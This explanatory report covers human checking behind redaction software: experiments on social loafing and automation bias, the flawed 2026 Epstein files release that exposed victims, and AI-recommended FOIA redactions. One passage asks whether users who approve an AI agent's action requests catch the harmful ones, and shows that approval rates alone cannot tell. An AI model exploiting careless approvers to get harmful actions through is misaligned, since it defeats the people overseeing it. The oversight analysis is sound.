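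These tests measured the models alone, without a person approving their output. An audit of Japanese cancer records, reported in *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* (2026), comes closer to a human sign-off. Two people checked 400 records that software had already de-identified and found no names, addresses or other direct identifiers. The researchers caution that records outside the sample could still contain some. Both auditors read about 30 of the same records to test their consistency. Since neither found anything, they agreed completely, but they would also have agreed if they had read nothing. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well they would spot a name.

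A more thorough approach is to have a person review every document. For *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* (2025), models suggested identifiers and an experienced annotator revised all 2,000 documents. This avoids the limits of sampling, but the annotator still started from the models' suggestions.

The person and the software can also work separately. In *Efficient and Accurate Extracting of Unstructured EHRs on Cancer Therapy Responses* (2020), people and software searched cancer notes in parallel, and the researchers removed everything that either had found. The software's highlights therefore could not influence the people. Comparing the two sets of marks would show what one had found and the other had missed, but not what both had missed. This method also requires someone to read every note in full, which is the work that pre-marking is supposed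 to reduce.

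## Experiments on a second checker behind a colleague or a machine

A manager who signs off a disclosure usually knows that a colleague, a program or both have already reviewed the file. This knowledge may lead to social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Most experiments on loafing in checking work use simulated cockpits, chemical plants or X-ray images, and most participants are students. None of the experiments described below involved redacting documents. They are better evidence that a second checker's behaviour changes than of how much it would change in a records office.

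### Two people watching one machine

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. A program announced most of these events and told the students what to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to watch and did multiplication problems.

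On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each missed 1.85 events independently, only about 0.6 would have got past both. The multiplication task may have distracted the second student, but a manager who approves disclosures usually has other work too. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, lists an aviation study by Mosier and colleagues (2001) as another that found no advantage for two-person crews. Skitka also mentions a companion experiment with pilots, in which these errors persisted in two-person crews, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

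These studies counted errors, so they could not show whether people had tried less hard. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, measured effort directly. Its 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automatic controller's 144 diagnoses, each of which took two clicks to verify. Half the participants believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

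People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Between them, each pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as much as the solo participants, independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. The controller never made a mistake in this experiment, so it measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) had already found that people sharing such a task checked less and were more likely to miss failures. But Cymek and colleagues point out that the solo participants in that study did so well that a pair had almost no room to do better.

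In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring of an automated system each found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined result was no better than one person's. A drop of that size can remove most of the benefit of a second person. For example, if someone working alone finds 80% of failures, each member of a pair would find 60%. Even if their mistakes were independent, the pair would find 84% together, only four percentage points more than one person alone.

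Adding people can make a team less reliable. Sagan (2004), whose calculation Cymek and colleagues cite, assumed that each new person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but a large enough team is less reliable.

The closest equivalent in disclosure work is an email asking two managers to approve the same file, where each can assume the other will open it.

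### When the second person sees the first one's work

More often, the manager checks after the officer and can see what the officer did. Cymek reports that Conte and Jacobs (1997) tested this order with people checking a document for errors. The second person spent less time on the document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first person was less reliable. A manager may therefore check a good records officer's work less carefully than a poor officer's.

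In experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw the verdicts of a reliable first checker cut back their own checking substantially. Those who saw no verdicts worked as hard as people checking alone. Pairs still found more defects than one person did, whether or not the second checker saw the first one's verdicts.

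Cymek then removed the extra tasks. In each of two experiments, about 60 people searched for the letter E in 320 computer-generated images made to resemble mammograms. Only one image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and the rest believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

In the first experiment, second inspectors did not see their partner's marks. Solo inspectors found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%. Within pairs, first inspectors found about 50% and second inspectors about 46%, so a pair would have found about 73% if the two members' mistakes were independent, close to the actual result. Neither member spent less time than solo inspectors did. Pairs also averaged more false alarms, 3.0 against 1.6 for solo inspectors.

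In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. The marks were complete and correct for the first 240 images, then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for inspectors working alone, but only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last 80 images, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine letters, almost the same as the 3.21 found by inspectors working alone. The pairs together found 67%, compared with 36% for one person.

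This result is more encouraging than those from the cockpit and the chemical plant, but the last 80 images were a lenient test. With no marks on the screen, the second inspector searched much as she would have alone. The "pair" also combined her finds with those of a first inspector whose real marks she had never seen. The experiment did not test the situation a manager is more likely to face, a page with nine names blacked out and a tenth still showing.

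Seeing the first inspector's marks made people less ready to add their own. Second inspectors averaged 0.4 false alarms over the whole experiment, against 3.8 for first inspectors and 1.6 for people working alone. In a disclosure, this caution would mean fewer needless black boxes, but it might also make a manager reluctant to add a box the officer had left out.

A second checker may also make the first one more careful. The first inspectors, who knew that their partner would see their marks, spent longer (8.9 seconds) than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). An officer who expects the manager to look at every box may likewise prepare the file more carefully.

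### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot only simulated the inspection, and the researchers supplied the marks. They marked every defect in the first 240 boards, but left 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80 unmarked.

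The researchers blurred each image except for a small square that followed the mouse, so they could record how much of the board a person uncovered and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the area and sped up from about 19 seconds per board to about 11. Afterwards, both said they had worked hard, done a good job and felt responsible for the task. But of the five defects without marks, people behind the robot found 3.3 on average and people working alone found 4.2, so those behind the robot missed about twice as many.

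Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people behind the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, which they call "looking but not seeing". They cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed an error, but missed the error and could not say what the information had been. If this is right, a record of every page a manager scrolled through, and for how long, could not show whether the manager had reviewed the pages carefully.

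The evidence for the effect is not strong. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, but their test statistic (Z = −1.83) gives a value that low only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two groups also had different practice. People working alone had been finding defects without help from the start, while those behind the robot had checked 240 boards on which it had missed nothing. People tend to overlook things they rarely find, even when they work alone, so rarity may explain some of the difference. A manager checking the output of good redaction software would face the same problem, because missed items would be rare.

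The robot still improved the overall result. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and so missed about 19. The robot and a person together missed 1.7 on average, assuming the person left the robot's correct marks in place. The researchers chose how accurate the robot would be, so the size of this gain does not carry over to real software. But adding a machine can weaken the human check and still reduce the total number of errors.

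Skitka found a similar trade-off when 80 students flew the simulated aircraft alone, some with the announcing program and some without it. Those with the program responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without. The breakdown shows where the program helped and where it hurt:

| Type of event | Correct with the program | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the program announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
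| 6 events that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |

The last figure in the right-hand column is the remainder after subtracting the other two from the total. (The report's discussion gives a slightly better result for unannounced events with the program, but only the figure in the table fits its totals.)

The students underestimated the program, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So people can express distrust of software when asked about it and still depend on it while they work.

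The value of five more correct responses depends on which errors the program adds. If the 88 events were phone numbers and the other 12 were names of police informants, the students without the program would have done the job more safely.

### Accountability and the signature

A signature is supposed to make people careful by making them answerable. The experiments suggest that this works best when people expect someone to measure their individual performance. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the task but expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and pairs of them again did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* compared the same three groups (alone, sharing, and sharing with individual feedback), and expecting feedback also reduced the loss of effort.

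Telling people they are accountable has had less consistent results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios, and making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the feeling may not have been the cause, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to tell enemies from friends. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they had been made accountable. Lerner (2003), reviewing wider research on accountability, concludes that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make matters worse, depending on the circumstances.

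By this standard, an approval record that holds only a name and a time provides weak accountability. It identifies the manager if a mistake comes to light, but he cannot learn from it how many names he has missed. Many missed names will never come to light, because a requester who receives a colleague's phone number has little reason to report it. A manager who signs 200 disclosures a year and hears nothing back is more like the people who shared a task without feedback than those who expected feedback. The office could change this by having someone recheck a random sample of his approvals and show him the results.

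If the office shows the checker only the names he exposed, he may expect blame only for those and protect himself by withholding too much. The requester is unlikely to find out, so the recheck should also count needless redactions and wrongly withheld emails.

For joint approvals, the record should also show what each person decided before they conferred, as OpenSAFELY's separate votes do. An entry of only "approved by HR and legal" gives a single result for the team, which is the condition in which loafing was worst.

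### What a high approval rate can show

An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers are paying attention may start with how often they approve requests. The same question comes up with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages and often ask a user's permission first. A user who approves nearly everything may be careless, or the agent's requests may nearly always be reasonable.

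Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 would do harm. Two users each refuse 30 requests, one after reading them and the other at random.

| | Reads the requests | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful requests refused | 27 of 30 | about 1 of 30 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3 of 970 | about 29 of 970 |

The two users had identical approval rates, but one stopped 90% of the harmful requests and the other stopped about 3%. If none of the requests had been harmful, a perfectly careful user would have approved all 1,000.

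The refusal rate becomes informative once someone has separately estimated how many requests should be refused. If 5% are harmful and a user refuses only 1%, at least four in five harmful requests got through, even if every refusal was correct. If she refuses 5% or more, the rate alone can't show that any got through, because she might have caught them all.

Approval rates for disclosures also miss corrections made before approval. At the housing charity, the manager found Colin Pryce's emails in Janet Pryce's file, had them taken out and then approved the file. A log of final decisions would show only an approval, although his review had prevented a breach. Recording what each reviewer changed would be more useful.

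Review time has similar limits as evidence of a careful check. A manager who approves a 410-page PDF after 40 seconds cannot have read it, but the robot experiment suggests that someone who spends as long as a careful reader may still miss more errors.

### How well the remedies hold up

Telling people to check, the simplest remedy, made no significant difference in the experiment with 144 students. Skitka told some of them that they could verify the program's instructions and others that they must. A third group was told to verify and also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, which made no significant difference either. Students who had learned about the bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just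 as many unannounced events.

If this result holds for redaction, a trained manager would question more of the software's unnecessary redactions but still miss names that the software did not highlight. A checkbox beside "I have checked this file for personal data" resembles the "Verify" prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

**Reading before seeing the marks** prevents the second person from relying on them. In Cymek and Manzey's chemical experiments, hiding the first checker's verdicts removed the loafing. The best evidence from professionals is a Dutch study of breast cancer screening, cited by Cymek, in which radiologists who could not see a colleague's findings detected slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. In Cymek's own experiments, pairs did about equally well with and without the marks, though those experiments used the lenient final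 test described above. The expected gain is therefore modest when the second person has nothing else to do, and perhaps larger when she is busy.

In a records office, blind reading also means giving the manager the unredacted emails, which exposes the colleague's illness to one more person. Reading everything twice also takes time. As a compromise, the manager could read 20 of Janet Pryce's 240 emails without the redaction boxes, mark what he would remove, and compare his marks with the officer's.

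**Planting known errors** has a precedent in airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Screeners then see threats more often, which should help because people are more likely to miss rare targets. The pictures can also be used to measure how many threats a screener catches. Cymek suggests fake targets as a way to improve results like hers, but did not test them. The case for planting errors in documents rests on research about rare targets and on the value of being able to measure how many errors a checker catches.

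An office could plant errors by removing some of the software's correct marks before the manager sees the file, so that he has to find real names in their real context. If he found 32 out of 40, his true detection rate for such names would probably be between about 64% and 91%, though he might do worse on names that the software misses. The office must also keep the planted errors out of the release. The safest way is to plant them in a separate practice copy and have him approve the real file afterwards, because restoring marks in a file he had already approved would change it and cancel an approval that covers only that exact version.

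Planted errors might also keep people alert by showing them that their work matters. Cymek similarly suggests training new screeners by placing them behind someone who is fairly reliable but not perfect, so that they learn from experience that a second check catches errors.

**Limiting workload** has indirect support. Second checkers who saw reliable marks slackened far more in the chemical experiments, where they had two other tasks, than in the image search, where they had none. Cymek also cites a 1993 experiment in which people caught fewer of an automated system's errors when they did several tasks at once. But the chemical and image experiments differed in other ways, and Cymek calls for a direct comparison.

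Workload limits how much a manager can read, whatever its effect on loafing. At 250 words per page, Janet Pryce's 410 pages hold about 100,000 words. The manager would need nearly six hours to go through them at the pace of the clinicians who marked medical notes. Skimming for names would be faster, but a manager with four such files to approve by Friday has probably not read them all closely.

**Giving the second person a different task** follows from the research on loafing, which finds that people try less hard when their work merely duplicates someone else's. It would also reduce the chance that both people miss the same thing. At the charity, the officer could check each name and box while the manager tried to identify the sick colleague from the finished PDF and the staff directory. The manager could also read some of the 2,860 emails the classifier had set aside. None of these experiments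 compared a pair doing different tasks with a pair repeating the same one. A drawback is that nobody would repeat the officer's own check, so an ordinary mistake with a black box could go unnoticed.

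## The Epstein files: several layers of review and exposed victims

None of those experiments involved a real disclosure. On 30 January 2026, the US Justice Department published more than three million pages of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. More than 500 people had redacted the files and several further teams had checked their work, but within days victims found their own names in the published pages.

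Two Department of Justice documents describe the review. *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated 4 January, gave reviewers their instructions. *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter the department sent to Congress on the day of the release, explains how the layers of review fitted together. The department also uses the letter to argue that it had obeyed the law, so the letter is evidence of what the department says it did.

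### Six million pages and a missed deadline

Epstein died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges, and a jury convicted his associate Ghislaine Maxwell in 2021 of helping him recruit and abuse underage girls. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law on 19 November 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish nearly all its unclassified records about them in a searchable form. The department could withhold victims' personal details, child sexual abuse material and a few other categories, but it could not redact anything to spare a public figure embarrassment. A reviewer could therefore err by exposing a victim or by hiding a name the public had a right to see.

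The department missed the 19 December deadline. By mid-January it had released 12,285 documents out of more than two million, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it has over 500 people reviewing millions of pages*. The letter puts the whole collection at more than six million pages. Many were duplicates, because offices had shared files over the years and the department had chosen to collect too much rather than too little.

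### What each reviewer had to do

A reviewer opened a document in the department's review platform and gave it one of five tags: responsive (covered by the Act), non-responsive, duplicate, error or foreign language. If it was responsive, she marked the redactions and picked the reasons for them from a list. She also typed the names of any government officials or politically exposed people into a notes box, for a later report to Congress.

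Under the protocol, she had to redact victims' names, birth dates, addresses, employers and medical details, along with the names of relatives or associates that could identify a victim. She also had to redact the names of most government employees and all email addresses, including Maxwell's, except Epstein's. In pictures, she had to redact the face of every woman except Maxwell and well-known public figures, because the department could not tell from a picture who was a victim.

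To help reviewers, the platform highlighted names from the department's confidential list of victims and some of their relatives and partners. Blanche (2025), then deputy attorney general, told Congress in December that the department had invited victims' lawyers to supply names. According to the protocol, the platform could miss misspelt names and highlight people who were not victims, so reviewers had to read every document in full.

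Highlighting did not work at all in Excel or image files. Under the protocol, reviewers were supposed to check these files carefully, but a reviewer used to seeing names highlighted in emails may see no highlights in a spreadsheet and assume that it names no victims.

The department also left some common first names off the list because they would have matched too many other people, even though witnesses had testified under them at Maxwell's trial. A reviewer who came across one of these names had to work out from the context whether it referred to the witness. Reviewers who noticed a victim who was not on the list had to email the document number, the name and their reasons to a central address.

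These warnings reflect an awareness of the danger of relying on the highlights. But as Skitka's flight experiment found, telling people to verify what a program shows them does not reliably make them notice what it has missed.

### Twenty-nine seconds a page

On 9 January, Tysen Duva, the head of the department's Criminal Division, emailed his reviewers that "we need reviewers to hit the 1,000-page mark each day". Polantz (2026), in *DOJ pleads with lawyers to get through ‘grind’ of Epstein files*, reports that he called the work a grind and wanted it over. The target allows about 29 seconds a page over an eight-hour day. The clinicians who marked identifiers in nursing notes would have read about 144 words in that time, a little over half of a 250-word page. The department's reviewers also had to decide whether a federal law covered the page, which the clinicians did not.

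Many pages would have taken less time than that, because they held few words or repeated something the reviewer had just read. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that more than two-thirds of the division's 232 assigned employees had missed the target about a week into the work. By then the division had reviewed about 209,000 pages, or roughly 900 per assigned employee. The target therefore reflects the pace the department wanted, and the real pace may have been much slower.

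Still, the schedule depended on something close to it. Six million pages divided among 500 people is 12,000 pages each, or twelve days' work at 1,000 pages a day. The department published 26 days after issuing the protocol.

Duva also told his staff that one person had reviewed more than 13,000 pages and that some had reviewed "close to none". In the experiments on shared checking, people who expected individual feedback kept up their effort. These reviewers also got individual feedback, but it covered the number of pages they had finished. A reviewer who slowed down to study a spreadsheet would have looked worse by that measure, even if she found a name that everyone else would have missed.

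### What each layer approved

The table sorts the layers by what each one examined. The facts come from the department's letter, which does not use these categories.

| Layer | What it examined | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|
| First level: more than 500 reviewers | Documents on screen, with names highlighted where that worked | View approval |
| Second level: 40 attorneys | A sample of the files from the first level | View approval of the sample |
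| New York prosecutors | Documents containing a known victim's name, especially sensitive documents, and a random sample of the rest | View approval of the selected documents |
| Florida prosecutors | The Florida files (36 attorneys), then the redactions in them (10 attorneys), then the results of searches for sensitive details | View approval, narrower at each stage |
| US Attorney in Manhattan | The process for material under court orders | Closest to scope approval |

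The 40 second-level attorneys included privacy specialists, but they could have read at most 8% of the pages if they worked at the same pace and for as many days as the first-level reviewers. The letter does not give the size of their sample. Even if a reviewer who never missed a name found no exposed names in a sample of 2,400 pages, that would not rule out 3,750 pages with exposed names among the three million.

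When the second-level attorneys found common errors, they told the first-level reviewers, who were supposed to correct the same errors in other files. This works for a misunderstanding that many reviewers share, such as one about whether to redact a lawyer's phone number. It does little to catch a surname that one reviewer overlooked once, because that mistake may not appear in the sample.

The New York review was better designed to catch rare and serious errors, because it combined a targeted search with a random sample of the remaining material. But it covered only material under court orders, such as grand jury records, and left out the material the Florida prosecutors were checking.

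The layers also relied on the same knowledge of who the victims were. The first-level highlights came from the list of victims, and the New York search looked for known victims' names. Neither would have flagged the name of a woman the department had not yet identified, so someone would have had to notice it while reading. If each reader has a 20% chance of noticing such a name, the first reader misses it 80% of the time. Adding a second level that sees 8% of documents lowers that only to about 79%, because the second reader rarely sees the document.

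As the department describes them, none of these layers included exact-file approval. Neither the protocol nor the letter mentions anyone comparing the published files with the versions reviewers had approved, or reopening the finished files to check them before they went online. Such a check would reveal a failure like the one in the Wells Fargo case, where nobody made the redactions the lawyer had marked. Nothing shows that this happened to the Epstein files.

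### What the certification covered

A federal court in Manhattan had allowed the department to release grand jury material and records covered by a protective order, provided that Jay Clayton, the US Attorney there, certified that his staff had rigorously reviewed them. He also had to certify that the review had found no released record that disclosed victims' details in a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy".

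The second part covers only what the review found, so it does not guarantee that the records are clean. If the review missed a name, it did not identify it, and Clayton could truthfully certify the result with the name still there. A weaker review therefore makes this part easier to satisfy. The requirement of rigour has to prevent that, but rigour is hard to judge from a description of who read what.

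The certification also covered only the records under the court's orders, though someone who read that a US Attorney had to certify the review might assume he was vouching for all three million pages.

This kind of certification can still be useful. It makes a named official responsible for having a process, and in New York it led the department to add the targeted search and the random sample. It resembles a lawyer's signature on discovery documents, which certifies a reasonable inquiry rather than a perfect result.

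### What got out

On 5 February, the department wrote to federal judges in New York that its staff were working around the clock on further searches. KIOS's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs while names in files* (2026) reports that, according to the department, victims and their lawyers had pointed out new victims and identifiers, such as nicknames, email addresses and family names. The department withdrew thousands of documents from its website.

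Some documents showed victims' full names. Others showed only a first name or only a surname, and the two were easy to put together. One survivor said she had seen lists of about 50 names with a single name redacted. A reviewer might produce such a list by blacking out the highlighted name and reading no further, but the list would look the same if the department had not known that anyone else on it was a victim.

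Names split across documents are harder for a reviewer to catch because each document may look harmless on its own, as with the two hospital tables. A travel record might give only a first name, and a bill from the same day might give only a surname.

Some black boxes in the department's December 2025 release had also covered text without removing it from the file. The department may not have drawn those boxes, because it generally published documents from third parties with any redactions they already had.

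The scale of the January failure is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Offers No Epstein Files Update 11 Months After Legal Deadline* reports that victims' lawyers alleged thousands of redactions were missing, which could expose nearly 100 women. If "thousands" means 3,000, that is about one missing redaction for every 1,000 pages released. That would be a respectable rate for human reviewers, but it is a poor measure of harm, because one page with a woman's full name and home address can expose her completely, however many other pages hide her name. The Act also required a searchable format, which let anyone look for a name across the whole release.

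### The dispute over name searches

Lawyers for victims claimed that the Department of Justice had not run even a basic search for their clients' names. The department's letter contradicts the broadest version of this claim, since it describes a search for known victims' names in the New York material and a search for sensitive victim information in the Florida files. The highlighting was also a kind of name search, although it left the decision to the reviewer.

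But the letter does not describe any search of the rest of the collection beyond highlighting and sampling. It also does not describe the check most relevant to the lawyers' complaint, a search of the finished files for every name on the list just before publication. That search would have missed misspellings and names in photographs, but it would have caught correctly spelt full names in ordinary text and needed far fewer people than the manual review.

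It is still unclear whether the department skipped that check or ran it with an incomplete list. The letter says that names were added to the list during the review, but not whether reviewers went back over the documents they had already finished. If a woman's name was added on 20 January, it might therefore be hidden in documents reviewed later but visible in those reviewed earlier.

Duplicates could produce the same result. The letter warned that different reviewers would probably redact copies of the same document differently. Reviewers can group identical files by hash and make one decision for all of them, but this misses an email quoted in ten replies, because each reply is a different file with its own hash.

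The proposed causes rest on evidence of very different strength:

| Possible cause | What is established | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete list | The department received new names and identifiers after publication | How many of the exposed names were missing from the list |
| Gaps in highlighting | It missed misspellings and did not work in Excel or image files | How many names got out this way |
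| Speed | The Criminal Division had a target of 1,000 pages a day | Whether slower reviewers exposed fewer names |
| Duplicates | The department expected reviewers to redact copies inconsistently | How many of the exposed names a reviewer had hidden in another copy |
| No search for known names | The letter describes searches of some material | Whether anyone searched the finished release |
| Disregard for victims' privacy | Survivors allege it in court | Whether it is true |

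The department could probably narrow this down by checking, for each exposed name, when it was added to the list, whether the platform had highlighted it, who had opened the document and whether a second reader had seen it. A later court filing identified the platform as Everlaw, which logs user actions, according to the department's privacy assessment.

The department's defence deserves weight, because Congress gave it 30 days to publish records that investigators had gathered over more than twenty years. It sought names from victims' lawyers, told reviewers to hide nearly every woman's face, and set up an inbox for victims who found mistakes. It also warned on the day of publication that its redactions would be inconsistent, but this did not help the women affected. Correcting the files afterwards depended partly on victims searching them for their own names.

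### Redactions that hid too much

The reviewers also redacted information they should have left visible. Under the Department of Justice protocol, they were not supposed to redact Epstein's email addresses. In November 2026, Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who is suing the department, pointed to an address it had blacked out and asked why he "of all" people would get this protection (Raw Story, *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert*, 2026).

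The most likely explanation may be an ordinary mistake. The protocol's general rule to redact email addresses and its exception for Epstein appear on the same page, separated by a long list of other identifiers, so a hurried reviewer could have remembered the rule and forgotten the exception. The court filings that Phang discussed also include instructions for applying redactions in batches, so one wrong decision could have spread to many documents. Neither explanation is proven.

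According to IBTimes UK, a 137-page report by the House Oversight Committee, published on 10 November 2026, found that officials had failed to redact survivors' details properly and raised the concern that other redactions concealed Epstein's associates. One example was an email about a torture video in which the department had blacked out the recipient's name. Members of Congress who saw the unredacted version said that he was a businessman. The example does not show why the department hid his name. Someone applying the email-address rule could have done so without meaning to protect him.

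Most of the extra review was meant to catch exposed victim information, not excessive redactions. According to the letter, staff spent virtually all of their review time on protecting victims' information, and the New York and Florida teams worked only on that. The only reviewers it describes as looking for excessive redactions are the 40 second-level attorneys. A release checked mainly for exposure will tend to hide too much, though the priority is easy to defend given the harm that exposure can do.

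The department also withheld whole documents. It published no foreign-language pages, because first-level reviewers could not tell whether the Act covered them. A reviewer who correctly tagged a document as foreign-language removed it from the release, whatever it contained. The department also withheld or redacted about 200,000 pages as legally privileged.

### Whether AI took part

Software helped choose what to redact, but no public evidence shows that AI did. The software highlighted names by matching them against a list, and a misspelling could make it miss a name, so it was not AI in the usual sense. The department's letter describes the review as manual and does not mention AI.

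The question arose again in November 2026, when the department filed a declaration in Phang's lawsuit. Raw Story, a left-leaning news site, reported that the declaration named Everlaw as the review platform and described a second round of review. Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but Raw Story said it was unclear whether reviewers had used them for the excerpts Phang discussed.

The Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Everlaw Platform* (2026), approved five days after the date of the review protocol, confirms that the platform includes an "AI Assistant". The assistant can pick out text, faces, places and keywords in uploaded records, and the platform can learn from a user's actions which documents to show next. The assessment covers the department's general use of Everlaw and never mentions Epstein. It says that the AI is designed to require "human verification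 by authorized DOJ users", but doesn't specify what they have to verify. Most of the safeguards it lists, such as identity cards, encryption and access logs, control who can enter the platform rather than what leaves it.

Some of the department's critics have claimed more than this evidence shows. Phang (2026) wrote on Substack that the department had admitted using AI software "to redact & withhold documents". The platform contains AI, but a lawyer can read a file on it and draw a black box by hand without using the AI.

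The lawyer Michael Popok inferred from the platform's translation feature that officials had probably used AI to translate the foreign-language files and so knew what was in them. He may be right, but the feature's existence does not show that officials used it.

Even the status of the declaration is in dispute. On 20 November, *DOJ SLIPS UP and ADMITS it used Translation and AI Software* (Legal AF, 2026), a post for Popok's podcast, called it a "sworn affidavit". A week later, Popok said that the department's chief technology officer had not sworn it under penalty of perjury and that Phang should ask the judge to strike it, according to Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026).

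Keough (2025), in *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions*, cited unnamed federal prosecutors who said the department had searched nearly all the Epstein documents with other AI tools. The claim comes from one local outlet's report, published before the January protocol, and the department's account does not confirm it.

If reviewers did use an AI tool to find names, the exposed names would need a different explanation, because such a tool may recognise a misspelling that a list would miss but overlook a name on the list. The public would still need to know whether the reviewer read the whole page or only accepted the tool's suggestions.

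### What the courts have decided

Phang sued in April 2026, and her *Complaint* (2026) accuses the department of violating the Act. According to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026), it alleges that the department missed the deadline, redacted documents improperly and withheld records that the law covers. In June, Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the department to start reviewing the foreign-language records. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) calls the Act "an unprecedented disclosure law". In July, ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026) reported that the department stood by its redactions. The department also argues that the Act does not require it to review foreign-language records and that Phang has no right to sue. In October, an appeals court refused to pause the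 review while the case continues.

On 9 November, Sullivan ordered the department to file the administrative record, the official collection of material behind its decisions. A certified list of the contents was due on 17 November and the full record on 1 December. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Gives DOJ 14 Days to Release FBI Notes*, he said that the court and the public should not have to piece the decisions together from material scattered across websites. Popok said that what the department had filed by late November was "a page and a half" long and omitted nine training videos. A full record could show what the department taught reviewers beyond the nine-page protocol, including how to apply redactions in batches.

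Five survivors are also suing the department in California under the Privacy Act of 1974 for disclosing their names, photographs and home addresses. To win, they must show that the department acted wilfully or intentionally. The UK regulator, by contrast, could fine the Northern Ireland police even though it accepted that their breach was unintentional. Under the US test, the layers of review matter as evidence of good faith, even though they failed to protect these women.

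The department asked the court to dismiss the claim. It acknowledged that it had "made some mistakes" but said Congress had given it a "herculean task", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed*. The department cited an internal memorandum and a letter from Blanche to Congress in support. The survivors allege that officials put speed ahead of privacy, ignored requests to remove information, and in some cases retaliated against women who had spoken publicly.

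On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi refused to dismiss the claim. Varona (2026) reports in *DOJ Can't Dodge Claim It Outed Epstein Victims' Private Info* that she found it plausible that the disclosure was wilful or intentional. She declined to use the department's documents to settle disputed facts at this stage, and noted that the survivors' account was compatible with the department having faced an enormous task. Her ruling lets the women try to prove that the department chose speed over privacy, even if it was overwhelmed, but does not find that it broke the law.

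In early December, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 4 for a second bill, which would let victims sue for their own files. The department told RadarOnline that it had complied with the first law, and that the new bill would force it to reveal victims' names and would punish career attorneys for doing their jobs (*House Passes New Bill to Compel Release of More Jeffrey Epstein Files*, 2026).

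## AI-recommended redactions in government information offices

It is unclear whether AI helped to redact the Epstein files, but several US agencies are openly testing or buying AI to redact other records requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 6 covers clearly unwarranted invasions of personal privacy, and exemption 7(E) covers some law enforcement techniques.

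### Customs and Border Protection's plan

In September 2026, The Washington Post reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), planned to have Google's AI tools recommend redactions to its FOIA staff. According to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, DHS expected to use AI on documents for more than 10% of FOIA requests by the end of that month, "around 100,000 to 140,000 in all". Staff would then review the cases to make sure requesters got "accurate and complete" information.

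This wording doesn't specify whether the figure counts requests or documents, but requests seems more likely. DHS received more than a million requests in fiscal year 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, and 100,000 to 140,000 is 10% to 14% of a million. Over 250 working days, staff would have to review 400 to 560 AI-marked requests a day.

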